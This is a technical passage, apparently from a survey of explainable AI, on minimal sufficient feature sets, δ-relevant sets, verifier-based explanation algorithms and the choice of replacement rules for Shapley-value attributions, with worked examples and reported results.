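A set of features that fully guarantees the output is often too large for anyone to read. Suppose a network has 101 binary features and outputs 1 when at least 51 of them are 1, and we want to explain its output when all 101 are 1. Every minimal sufficient set has 51 features, because with only 50 held at 1 the rest could all be 0. No feature is necessary, and all 101 are relevant. But if the free features are independent fair coin tosses, holding just 16 features at 1 keeps the output at 1 about 96% of the time. The other 35 features in a sufficient set are needed only when unusually many of the free features are 0.

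Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, relax the guarantee accordingly. For inputs made of zeros and ones, they call a set S δ-relevant if

P( f(y) = f(v) | y agrees with v on S ) ≥ δ,

where y is a random input with all combinations equally likely. The table gives this probability for the four-feature network at (1,1,1,1).

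| Features held at 1 | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.375 |
| x₄ | 0.375 |
| x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 0.75 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

If 0.75 is high enough, the explanation can cite x₁ alone. Any higher requirement takes two features.

For networks that output a score, Macdonald and colleagues measure the expected distortion,

D(S) = E[ ½ (f(v) − f(y))² ],

and look for the smallest set that keeps it below a limit. The idea comes from lossy compression, with the set as a compressed description of the input and the distortion as the resulting error. When outputs are 0 or 1, a set is δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. For {x₁}, the distortion is 0.125.

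δ-relevant sets are harder to reason about than sufficient sets. A sufficient set stays sufficient when we add features, but holding one more feature fixed can lower the probability of keeping the output. At (1,0,0,1), the four-feature network outputs 0. A completely random input gives 0 with probability 0.625, but if we hold x₁ at 1, the probability falls to 0.25. So even if we can't drop any single feature from a δ-relevant set, we may still be able to drop several at once. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) describes the counterpart of contrastive sets, which are sets of features that change the class with more than a given probability when we change them.

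### Why small sets are hard to find

Macdonald and colleagues prove that, for ½ ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. PP contains problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property. In NP^PP, checking a proposed solution may require solving a PP problem. Here, the proposed solution is a set of features, and checking it means counting how many of the possible completions keep the output.

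Approximating the size of the smallest set is also hard. Citing all d features gives a set at most d times the size of the smallest one. Macdonald and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any fixed α between 0 and 1, so none can guarantee a much better factor than citing every feature does.

The proof uses satisfiability, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Given a formula, one builds a function that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if a long extra list of features are all 1, and explains its output when every feature is 1. The steps are:

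1. The function uses the AND of several copies of each variable in place of the variable itself. A variable is then almost always 0 when its copies are random.
2. If some assignment makes the formula true, we can hold the copies of its true variables at 1 and leave the rest random. The formula then almost always receives that assignment, so a small set keeps the output at 1 with high probability.
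3. If no assignment makes the formula true, the output is 1 only when the whole extra list is 1. We then have to hold nearly all of that list fixed.
4. We can make the extra list as long as we like, within polynomial limits. An algorithm that estimated the size of the smallest set even roughly could therefore tell whether the formula can be true.

Macdonald and colleagues prove these results for Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks of constant depth and moderate size can represent. (A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.) The results therefore apply to neural networks in general, but they concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. In practice, Macdonald and colleagues give each feature a score between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to keep both the distortion and the total score low. This works on image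 classifiers but isn't guaranteed to find a set close to the smallest one.

Even when a full guarantee is required, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, as Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*. Checking whether one set is sufficient is already NP-hard, and under standard assumptions, finding the smallest one can take exponentially many such checks.

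The smallest sufficient set is much easier to find for an additive network, whose score is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Suppose the score is 3 above the threshold, and changing each of four features could lower it by at most 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. We can let the first two features vary, since together they lower the score by at most 2.5. Letting the third vary too could lower it by 4.5 in total, enough to change the decision, so the smallest sufficient set is the third and fourth features.

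Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again if the network instead adds up functions of small groups of features, even when a constant limits the size of each group. One of their remedies is to bound each function separately. For example, suppose the score is g(x₁, x₂) + h(x₂, x₃), and we hold x₁ and x₃ at 1. If x₂ = 0, then g = −2 and h = 3, and if x₂ = 1, then g = 3 and h = −2. The score is 1 either way, so {x₁, x₃} is sufficient. But bounding g and h separately gives a lower bound of −4, as if x₂ could be 0 in g and 1 in h. The method therefore never certifies an insufficient set, but it may include more features than necessary.

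### Deleting features one at a time

Most methods for neural networks look for a minimal set, which may not be the smallest. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic algorithm. It starts with all features in the set and goes through them once. For each feature, it uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a network, to check whether the set would still be sufficient without that feature. If so, it deletes the feature.

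At (1,1,1,1), the four-feature network gives the following steps:

| Feature tested | Features still held at 1 | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₃, x₄ | yes, if x₁ = 0 | keep x₁ |
| x₂ | x₁, x₃, x₄ | no | delete x₂ |
| x₃ | x₁, x₄ | yes, if x₂ = x₃ = 0 | keep x₃ |
| x₄ | x₁, x₃ | no | delete x₄ |

The result is {x₁, x₃}. One pass is enough, because if we cannot delete a feature from the set, we still cannot delete it after the set shrinks.

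If we test x₃ before x₂, we get {x₁, x₂} instead. The order can also change the set's size. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1), testing x₁ first gives {x₂, x₃}, while testing it last gives {x₁}.

A verifier can check whether a set of features is sufficient by calculating the range of values that each neuron can take. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small ReLU network whose input is (0,1,1) and whose scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. They hold the last two features at 1 and let the first vary from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Propagating these ranges through the network gives scores between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so the last two features are sufficient for the decision.

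In larger networks, these ranges are often too wide to settle the question, because the calculation ignores how neurons vary together. The verifier can then split the problem into cases, such as one where a given ReLU neuron is active and one where it outputs 0. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers usually have a time limit.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows what happens when a verifier runs out of time. The example is a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features, each of which may change by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that x₁ to x₅ can all vary without changing the decision, then finds a counterexample when x₆ varies too. It runs out of time on x₇, proves that x₈ can also vary, and runs out of time again on x₉. The usual algorithm returns {x₆, x₇, x₉}, which is sufficient but may not be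 minimal, since x₇ and x₉ might be removable.

De Palma and colleagues instead label x₇ as unknown and let it vary in later checks. The verifier then finds counterexamples for both x₈ and x₉. The resulting set, {x₆, x₇, x₈, x₉}, is larger but separates the features with a known counterexample from x₇, which the verifier could not settle.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that testing each feature separately and deleting all those that pass saves time but is unsound. In the four-feature network, x₂ and x₃ each pass alone, but deleting both destroys the guarantee. Their method, FAME, calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could help a rival class, and deletes a group of features only if their combined effect cannot overturn the decision.

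### Set sizes and run times

These methods usually let each free feature vary only slightly around its actual value. The table gives average results for images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Source | Images and network | Largest change per feature | Features in the set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | digits, 20 ReLU neurons | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
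| De Palma and colleagues | digits, about 230,000 ReLU neurons | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | digits, convolutional network | 0.05 | 122 | 6 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | traffic signs, convolutional network | 0.01 | 322 | 7 seconds |

The rows differ in both network and permitted change, so they do not show which method is better. For the largest network, the set contains 452 of the 784 pixels in a digit image. The verifier found no counterexamples in its four hours per image, so any of those 452 pixels might be unnecessary. With De Palma and colleagues' treatment of unknown features, the time fell to about 74 minutes, and the sets had 457 pixels, 207 of them with a counterexample. These figures are averages over only three images.

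Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier method, on the same networks. For the convolutional network on traffic signs, VeriX+ took 185 seconds and returned 338 features on average. FAME was faster on all four networks and returned smaller sets on three. On the fourth, its sets had 333 features, compared with 313 for VeriX+. FAME is faster because it uses approximate bounds, so its sets are sufficient but not necessarily minimal. Checking them with an exact verifier reduced the average set for the digits network from 122 pixels to 114 and raised the time to 34 seconds.

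Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network's output ranges contain the original outputs, so any set of inputs sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. When a check fails only because of the merging, the algorithm splits some neurons again. The method reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

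### Testing a single replacement

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) avoids verifiers by replacing missing features with a fixed value, such as the feature's average. It defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the score above a chosen threshold when we replace all the others this way. The sufficiency score for testing a finished attribution uses the same idea.

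Their algorithm repeatedly replaces the feature whose replacement lowers the score least, until it has replaced them all. It then restores features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. With 0 as the replacement value, it might replace x₄, x₃, x₂ and x₁ in the four-feature network, in that order. Restoring x₁ is not enough, but restoring x₂ as well brings the output back to 1, so the subset is {x₁, x₂}. The algorithm then looks for further subsets only among the remaining features, so it cannot find {x₁, x₃}.

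These subsets can lack the full guarantee. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the input is (1,0). If the replacement value is 0, then {x₁} passes the test because x₂ is already 0. But changing x₂ to 1 would overturn the decision, so {x₁} does not guarantee it. The only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}.

Bassan and colleagues checked how often such subsets are sufficient when the other features can vary within a small region. They were sufficient in 22% of cases for digits, 6% for traffic signs and 0% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For Anchors, which looks for sufficient features by sampling altered inputs, the rates were 25%, 17% and 3%. A user should therefore not read the subsets as guarantees, although they may still pass Carter and colleagues' own test, which concerns only one replacement value.

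### Actual causes

Research on actual causality, which studies what caused a particular event, defines similar sets. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a set of features is an actual cause of an output if changing those features, perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values, would change the output, and no smaller part of the set has this property. If a network's inputs do not affect one another, the actual causes of its output are the contrastive sets. At (1,1,1,1), x₁ = 1 is one cause of the output, and the pair x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 is another.

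Chockler and Halpern also proposed a degree of responsibility, in 2004. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features we have to change before changing this one alone would change the output. For x₁, k is 0, so the responsibility is 1. For x₂, we first have to change x₃, so k is 1 and the responsibility is ½. The responsibility of x₃ is also ½, and that of x₄ is 0. In the network with 101 features, each feature has a responsibility of 1/51 because we have to change 50 others before it becomes decisive. These scores measure how close a feature is to being necessary, not its share of the output, and they add up to 2 for the four-feature network.

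In *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), Chockler and Halpern apply Halpern's definition of an explanation to images. An explanation must guarantee the output and include part of an actual cause. Both conditions apply only to the situations that the recipient considers possible. If all inputs are possible, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} both explain the four-feature network's output. But for someone who already knows that x₂ = 1, the explanation is x₁ alone.

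### Guarantees about inputs that never occur

A full guarantee covers every combination of values for the free features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that, in the four-feature network, x₂ records whether a loan applicant has a salary and x₃ records whether they have a pension. If every applicant has at least one of the two, x₁ alone guarantees the output for every applicant. The full definition still requires the explanation to include x₂ or x₃, because it also covers an applicant with neither.

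The usual reply is to restrict the domain to inputs that can occur. The duality still holds, since its proof works for any set of inputs that includes v. But restricting the domain can change what we are explaining, as correlated XOR shows. Network A computes X₁ XOR X₂, and network B computes NOT (X₁ XOR X₄).

| Inputs covered by the guarantee | Minimal sufficient sets for A | Minimal sufficient sets for B |
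|---|---|---|
| all 32 | {X₁, X₂} | {X₁, X₄} |
| the eight that occur | {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄} | {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄} |

With the restricted domain, X₁ is necessary and X₂ and X₄ are replaceable, which matches the strong relevance of X₁ to the label and the weak relevance of X₂ and X₄. But the explanation no longer shows that A ignores X₄ and B ignores X₂, because any network that is right on the eight rows gets the same sets. The restricted domain suits someone who wants to know which inputs determine the output in cases that actually occur. An auditor who wants to know how the network would respond to faulty or manipulated data needs the larger domain.

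Verifier-based methods usually restrict the inputs differently, by allowing only small changes around the original. This still allows unrealistic inputs, since changing each pixel slightly and independently produces noise that a camera may never record, and it excludes realistic inputs that are further away. If no small change can overturn a decision, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no pixels, however much the network relied on the picture. Boumazouza and colleagues averaged their results only over images whose classification a small change could overturn. Sets found this way show which pixels we have to hold fixed to protect a decision from small changes, but not what distinguishes a picture of one traffic sign from a picture of another.

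δ-relevant sets offer another way to give unlikely inputs less weight, because we can replace the uniform distribution with a more realistic one. However, Macdonald and colleagues draw the free features without regard to the values of the fixed ones. In correlated XOR, if we hold X₂ at 0 and draw X₄ from its usual distribution, X₄ is 0 half the time, although the two are never equal in the data. To avoid such combinations, we would have to draw the free features from cases that match the fixed ones, and A and B would again become indistinguishable.

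## Dividing credit among inputs and choosing what replaces a removed one

Minimal sufficient sets show which features can guarantee a decision, but not how much each feature contributed to the score. The most popular way to measure contributions is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. An attribution treats the features as the players and divides the model's score among them.

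### The formula and its axioms

To calculate Shapley values, we need a number v(S) for every set S of features, which stands for the score when only the features in S are present. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which the features in S come first and i comes next. So if we add the features one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average change in v when we add feature i.

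Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, prove that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms, provided that v is 0 for the empty set:

- Symmetry: two features get the same score if adding either one to any set of the other features gives the same v.
- Null element: a feature that never changes v gets 0.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two functions v₁ and v₂, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for v₁ and v₂.
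- Efficiency: the scores add up to v for the full set of features.

In an attribution, v(∅) is the model's score with every feature absent. It is usually not 0, so we subtract it from every v(S). Efficiency then becomes completeness, which means the features' attributions add up to f(x) − v(∅).

These axioms concern only v, which depends on the replacement rule, our choice of values to stand in for absent features. But they sound like guarantees about the model. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), for example, takes the null axiom to mean that a feature with no connection to the model's output gets a score of zero.

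### Different replacements, different scores

The four-feature network x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) shows how much this choice matters. We explain its output of 1 at (1,1,1,1), and start by replacing absent features with 0. The feature x₄ never changes the output, so its score is 0 and we only need the six orders of the other three. The output becomes 1 once x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃ are present. In four of the orders, x₁ comes second or third, so adding it changes the output and it gets the credit. In the other two, x₁ comes first, and the credit goes to the next feature, which is x₂ in one order and x₃ in the other. The scores for x₁ through x₄ are therefore 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0.

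Alternatively, we can average the output over all values of the absent features, with every combination equally likely.

| Features present | v(S), absent features set to 0 | v(S), absent features averaged |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3/8 |
| x₁ | 0 | 3/4 |
| x₂ or x₃ or both | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 |

With the averaged values, the formula gives

φ₁ = ⅓(3/4 − 3/8) + ⅙(1 − 1/2) + ⅙(1 − 1/2) + ⅓(1 − 1/2) = 11/24,

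φ₂ = φ₃ = ⅓(1/2 − 3/8) + ⅙(1 − 3/4) = 1/12.

The scores now add up to 5/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 3/8.

We can also take the replacement values from a particular comparison input. The next table includes two inputs that get the output 0.

| What replaces absent features | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| the average over all inputs | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
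| values from (0,1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| values from (1,0,0,1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

When the comparison input is (0,1,1,1), the scores are attribution A from the first section, which gave x₁ all the credit. If we use the last two comparison inputs equally often, we get the average of their rows, which is attribution B, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). So A and B are both Shapley values of the same network at the same input, and both satisfy all four axioms. They differ because they use different comparison inputs. In the last row, x₁ scores zero because it is 1 in both the original input and the comparison input, so it cannot account for the difference between their outputs. This zero does not mean that the network ignores x₁.

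We therefore need to know the replacement rule to interpret a Shapley value. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that, despite the uniqueness result, there are many Shapley values, which differ in how they refer to the model, the training data and the context of the explanation. Some versions retrain the model on every subset of features, so their scores describe a family of models.

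The replacement distribution can also make a symmetric function look asymmetric. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. At (2,2), the first feature gets 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and the second gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, although the model treats them alike. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* presents an example of this kind as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the result makes sense because the feature further from its average moves the output further from its average. Their reply seems right if we want to explain why an output is unusual.

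### When one input is a copy of another

If the features are independent of one another, it makes no difference whether we draw the absent ones with or without regard to the present ones. If they are correlated, there are two main options:

- Conditional replacement draws the absent features from cases that match the present ones, so v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].
- Interventional replacement draws the absent features from their usual distribution, whatever the values of the present ones.

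Janzing and colleagues compare them on a model that reads only its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 half the time. We explain the output at (1,1).

| Features present | v(S), conditional | v(S), interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x₂ alone is present. Conditional replacement then sets x₁ to 1, because x₁ always equals x₂. Interventional replacement sets x₁ to 0 half the time. With conditional replacement, each feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets the average, 0.25. With interventional replacement, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

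Janzing and colleagues think conditional replacement is wrong because it gives credit to a feature that doesn't affect the model's output. The null axiom still holds, since x₂ changes the conditional v, but someone who reads the scores wants to know about f. The case for interventional replacement is that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the program. We can change one of those numbers without changing the others, and interventional replacement calculates the average effect of doing so.

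Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, in a 2017 paper that defined v by conditional replacement. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which amounts to interventional replacement. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake because they think the interventional version is the right quantity to compute.

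They also tested both rules on linear models, taking αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct score for feature j, where αⱼ is the feature's weight. The interventional scores were closer to the correct ones on both artificial data and smartphone sensor measurements. But the test adds little to the argument, because that formula is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model.

### Inputs that never occur

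The main objection to interventional replacement is that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. In the copy example, these are (1,0) and (0,1). Training did nothing to determine the model's outputs on them, so the explanation of an ordinary input may depend on how the model happens to treat impossible ones.

For example, networks A and B from correlated XOR compute X₁ XOR X₂ and NOT (X₁ XOR X₄), which differ only on such inputs. The table gives their Shapley values at (1,0,0,1,1), where both output 1.

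| Network and replacement rule | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, interventional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, interventional | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A or B, conditional | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |

The conditional scores are the same for A and B and divide credit according to which features contain the information the output depends on. The interventional scores show which inputs each network uses.

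A developer can exploit the dependence on impossible inputs. Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants. The input x₁ is 1 for men, x₂ is 1 for applicants with the title "Mr" and always equals x₁, and x₃ is 1 for applicants with a degree. Half the applicants are men, half have a degree, and sex and degree are independent. One model uses only x₁, so it openly selects men. A second model outputs the majority value of the three inputs. Since x₁ and x₂ always agree, they form the majority, and the second model also shortlists exactly the men. The table gives the scores for a man with a degree.

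| Model and replacement rule | Sex | Title | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads only sex, interventional | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| majority, interventional | 5/24 | 5/24 | 1/12 |
| majority, each absent feature drawn separately | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| either model, conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

When the company switches to the majority model, the interventional score for sex falls by more than half and the degree gets some credit, but the decision about every real applicant stays the same. If we draw every absent feature separately, so that sex and title can disagree even when both are absent, the degree looks as important as sex. These scores accurately describe the majority function, which does respond to the degree when sex and title disagree, but they are misleading about how the company selects people.

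Conditional replacement prevents this trick, but it lets anyone who prepares the data dilute a feature's score by adding copies of the feature. If a table contains m identical columns and the model reads one of them, each column gets a conditional score of 1/(2m) in the copy example. With ten columns, the one that the model reads gets 0.05. Conditional replacement doesn't remove suppressors either. In the earlier model x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is pure noise, the conditional scores at (−0.5, −1.5) are about 0.27 for x₁ and 0.73 for x₂.

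*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two applications that the choice between interventional and conditional scores should depend on how they will be used. Interventional scores are true to the model, and conditional scores are true to the data. Someone debugging network A therefore needs interventional scores, while someone who wants to know which measurements contain the information behind its outputs needs conditional ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and calculates both versions.

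### Using knowledge of causes

Neither rule takes into account which features influence which in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a rule that does. It replaces the absent features with the values they would take if someone set the present ones from outside and that change could affect other features.

In the copy example, suppose x₂ causes x₁. Setting x₂ to 1 then makes x₁ equal 1, so v({x₂}) = 1 and each feature gets 0.25, as with conditional replacement. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, or the two merely have a common cause, setting x₂ does not affect x₁, so v({x₂}) = 1/2. The scores are then 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as with interventional replacement.

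The method also divides each score into a direct and an indirect part. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂'s score of 0.25 is entirely indirect, since the model does not use x₂. This split removes much of the conflict between the two camps, because a reader can see both that x₂ matters in the world and that it is not used by the model.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* uses causal knowledge differently, by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. With conditional replacement, whichever of x₁ and x₂ causes the other always comes first and gets the whole 0.5. The method drops the symmetry axiom.

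Both approaches require a causal ordering of the features, which we may not be able to infer from the model and its data. They also change what we are explaining. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the numbers that enter the program, while causal Shapley values are based on interventions on the person or object those numbers describe.

### Credit for irrelevant features

A more basic criticism applies even when the features are independent. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that Shapley values, as SHAP defines them, can give a nonzero score to a feature that is in no minimal sufficient set and a score of zero to a feature that is in one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary features.

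| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We explain the output of 1 at (1,1). Holding x₁ at 1 guarantees this output for any x₂, and changing x₁ changes the output. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, so x₁ is necessary and x₂ is irrelevant.

With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 3/4. It is 1 when x₁ = 1 and 5/4 when x₂ = 1. The Shapley values are

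φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0,

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.

So the necessary feature, x₁, gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets all the credit. Adding x₁ first raises the average output by 1/4, and adding it after x₂ lowers the average by 1/4, so the two effects cancel.

The SHAP scores correctly divide the 1/4 difference between the output of 1 and the average of 3/4. The value x₂ = 1 raises the average output because it makes a large difference whenever x₁ is 0. But a doctor or an auditor who sees a zero next to x₁ will conclude that x₁ had no effect, when it is the only feature that could change the output.

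Létoffé and colleagues also give a classifier with three features that predicts class 1 whenever x₁ = 1. At (1,1,2), the necessary feature x₁ scores 0, while the irrelevant features x₂ and x₃ score 0.083 and −0.5. This example depends on the odd choice to average the class labels 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were quantities. If we instead explain the probability of class 1, in line with the earlier discussion of outputs, x₁ gets 1/2 and the other two get 0.

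But a better choice of score doesn't always help. In the decision tree mentioned earlier, which outputs 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, x₁ is irrelevant to the output of 0 at (0,0,0,0). Yet the Shapley value of x₁ is 11/64, or about 0.17, while the other features get about −0.12 each. The score is positive because the tree can output 1 only if x₁ is 0, so x₁ = 0 raises the output on average, even though the output here is 0.

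Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures for continuous functions, including ones whose output cannot change abruptly, so the problem extends beyond decision trees and functions with jumps. These examples don't show how often it occurs in trained networks.

### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the fault lies in averaging the output, not in Shapley's axioms. They keep the formula but change v:

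v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise.

A feature now gets credit only in orders where adding it completes a guarantee. In the two-feature example, adding x₁ completes the guarantee in both orders, so x₁ scores 1 and the other feature scores 0. In the decision tree, x₁ scores 0 and each of the other features scores 1/3.

We can prove that this always gives irrelevant features a score of 0 and relevant features a score above 0. Suppose feature i is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, and that adding it to S gives a sufficient set. That larger set contains a minimal sufficient set, which cannot include i, so S was already sufficient. Feature i therefore never changes v and scores 0. Now suppose i belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Adding i to the rest of that set changes v from 0 to 1. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient,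 so no negative change can cancel this one, and i scores above 0.

For the four-feature network at (1,1,1,1), the corrected scores are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, the same as when we replace absent features with 0. The two rules agree because, for this function, if the output stays at 1 with every absent feature set to 0, it also stays at 1 for all other values of those features.

This supports the claim that Shapley's formula can respect relevance, but the axioms give less reason to prefer it when v can only be 0 or 1. Bienvenu and colleagues make this point about databases, where a set of facts either is or isn't enough to produce an answer. Linearity has no clear meaning there, because the sum of two such functions can equal 2 and so may not correspond to any yes-or-no question. Efficiency fixes the total at 1 regardless of the question, so adding a new relevant fact changes the share of every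 other fact. Only symmetry and the null axiom seem clearly desirable to them.

Bienvenu and colleagues propose scoring each element by summing weights over the minimal sufficient sets that contain it, where each set's weight depends on its size. If the weight is 1 divided by the size, the four-feature network's scores are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. These are also Shapley values, with v(S) defined as the number of minimal sufficient sets contained in S. The corrected scores make x₁ four times as important as x₂, while these make it only twice as important, although both start from the same minimal sufficient sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Because both are Shapley values, the axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

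Another limitation is that the corrected v treats all insufficient sets alike. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, point out that one such set may rule out far more ways of changing the output than another. In their example, any two of three features guarantee the decision, so the corrected scores are 1/3 each. The contrastive sets are also the three pairs. Changing both features in a pair can overturn the decision in

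- one way for {x₁, x₂};
- four ways for {x₁, x₃};
- two ways for {x₂, x₃}.

Huang and colleagues count how many of these changes a set S rules out by holding at least one feature in the pair fixed, and divide by the number of contrastive sets. The Shapley formula then divides the credit for each pair equally between its two features:

φ₁ = ⅓(1/2 + 4/2) = 5/6,

φ₂ = ⅓(1/2 + 2/2) = 1/2,

φ₃ = ⅓(4/2 + 2/2) = 1.

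The third feature now ranks first because it takes part in six of the seven changes. The four-feature network's decision can be overturned in two ways, by changing x₁ or by changing x₂ and x₃ together. The scores are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which is attribution B again.

Corrected scores still depend on which inputs they are computed over, so the choice between conditional and interventional replacement becomes a choice of domain. Over all 32 inputs in correlated XOR, network A's corrected scores are 1/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. Over the eight inputs that occur, they are 2/3 for X₁ and 1/6 each for X₂ and X₄, and network B's scores are the same.

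The domain matters in practice because checking sufficiency over all inputs is hard for large networks. nuSHAP, the software for corrected scores, can instead check it on a sample by testing whether every sampled input that agrees with the original on S gets the same output. In a sparse sample, a small set S can pass this test because no other sampled input agrees with the original on it. A single measurement with many decimal places could count as sufficient because its value is unique in the sample, just as a social security number determined every diagnosis in the earlier table.

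Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the highest ranks. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.37 for a model of census data and 0 for a network that recognises handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, which fits the digits but not the irises. The results show that the choice of v often changes the ranking, but not which ranking is better, because the tools measure different things.

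### Errors from sampling

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v for every set of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets. SHAP therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, and the estimates can be wrong even when the definition suits the purpose.

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, measured this on networks that classify handwritten digits. In these networks, signals are 0 or 1 and each connection has a weight of 0 or 1, or in some versions −1, 0 or 1. Some pixels are disconnected, meaning that all their connections to the next layer have zero weight, so they cannot affect the output. Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant if its SHAP score was further from zero than a fixed threshold, and checked how many of the relevant pixels were disconnected.

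| Sample size | Disconnected pixels among those counted as relevant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.45% | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46.34% | 38.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 36.95% | 173.6 seconds |

On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no influence on the network. With interventional replacement, the exact Shapley value of a pixel with no influence is 0, so if SHAP is meant to estimate that value, these scores are estimation errors. The percentage falls with larger samples, which fits this explanation. It also depends on the relevance threshold, because a higher threshold would exclude more of the small accidental scores.

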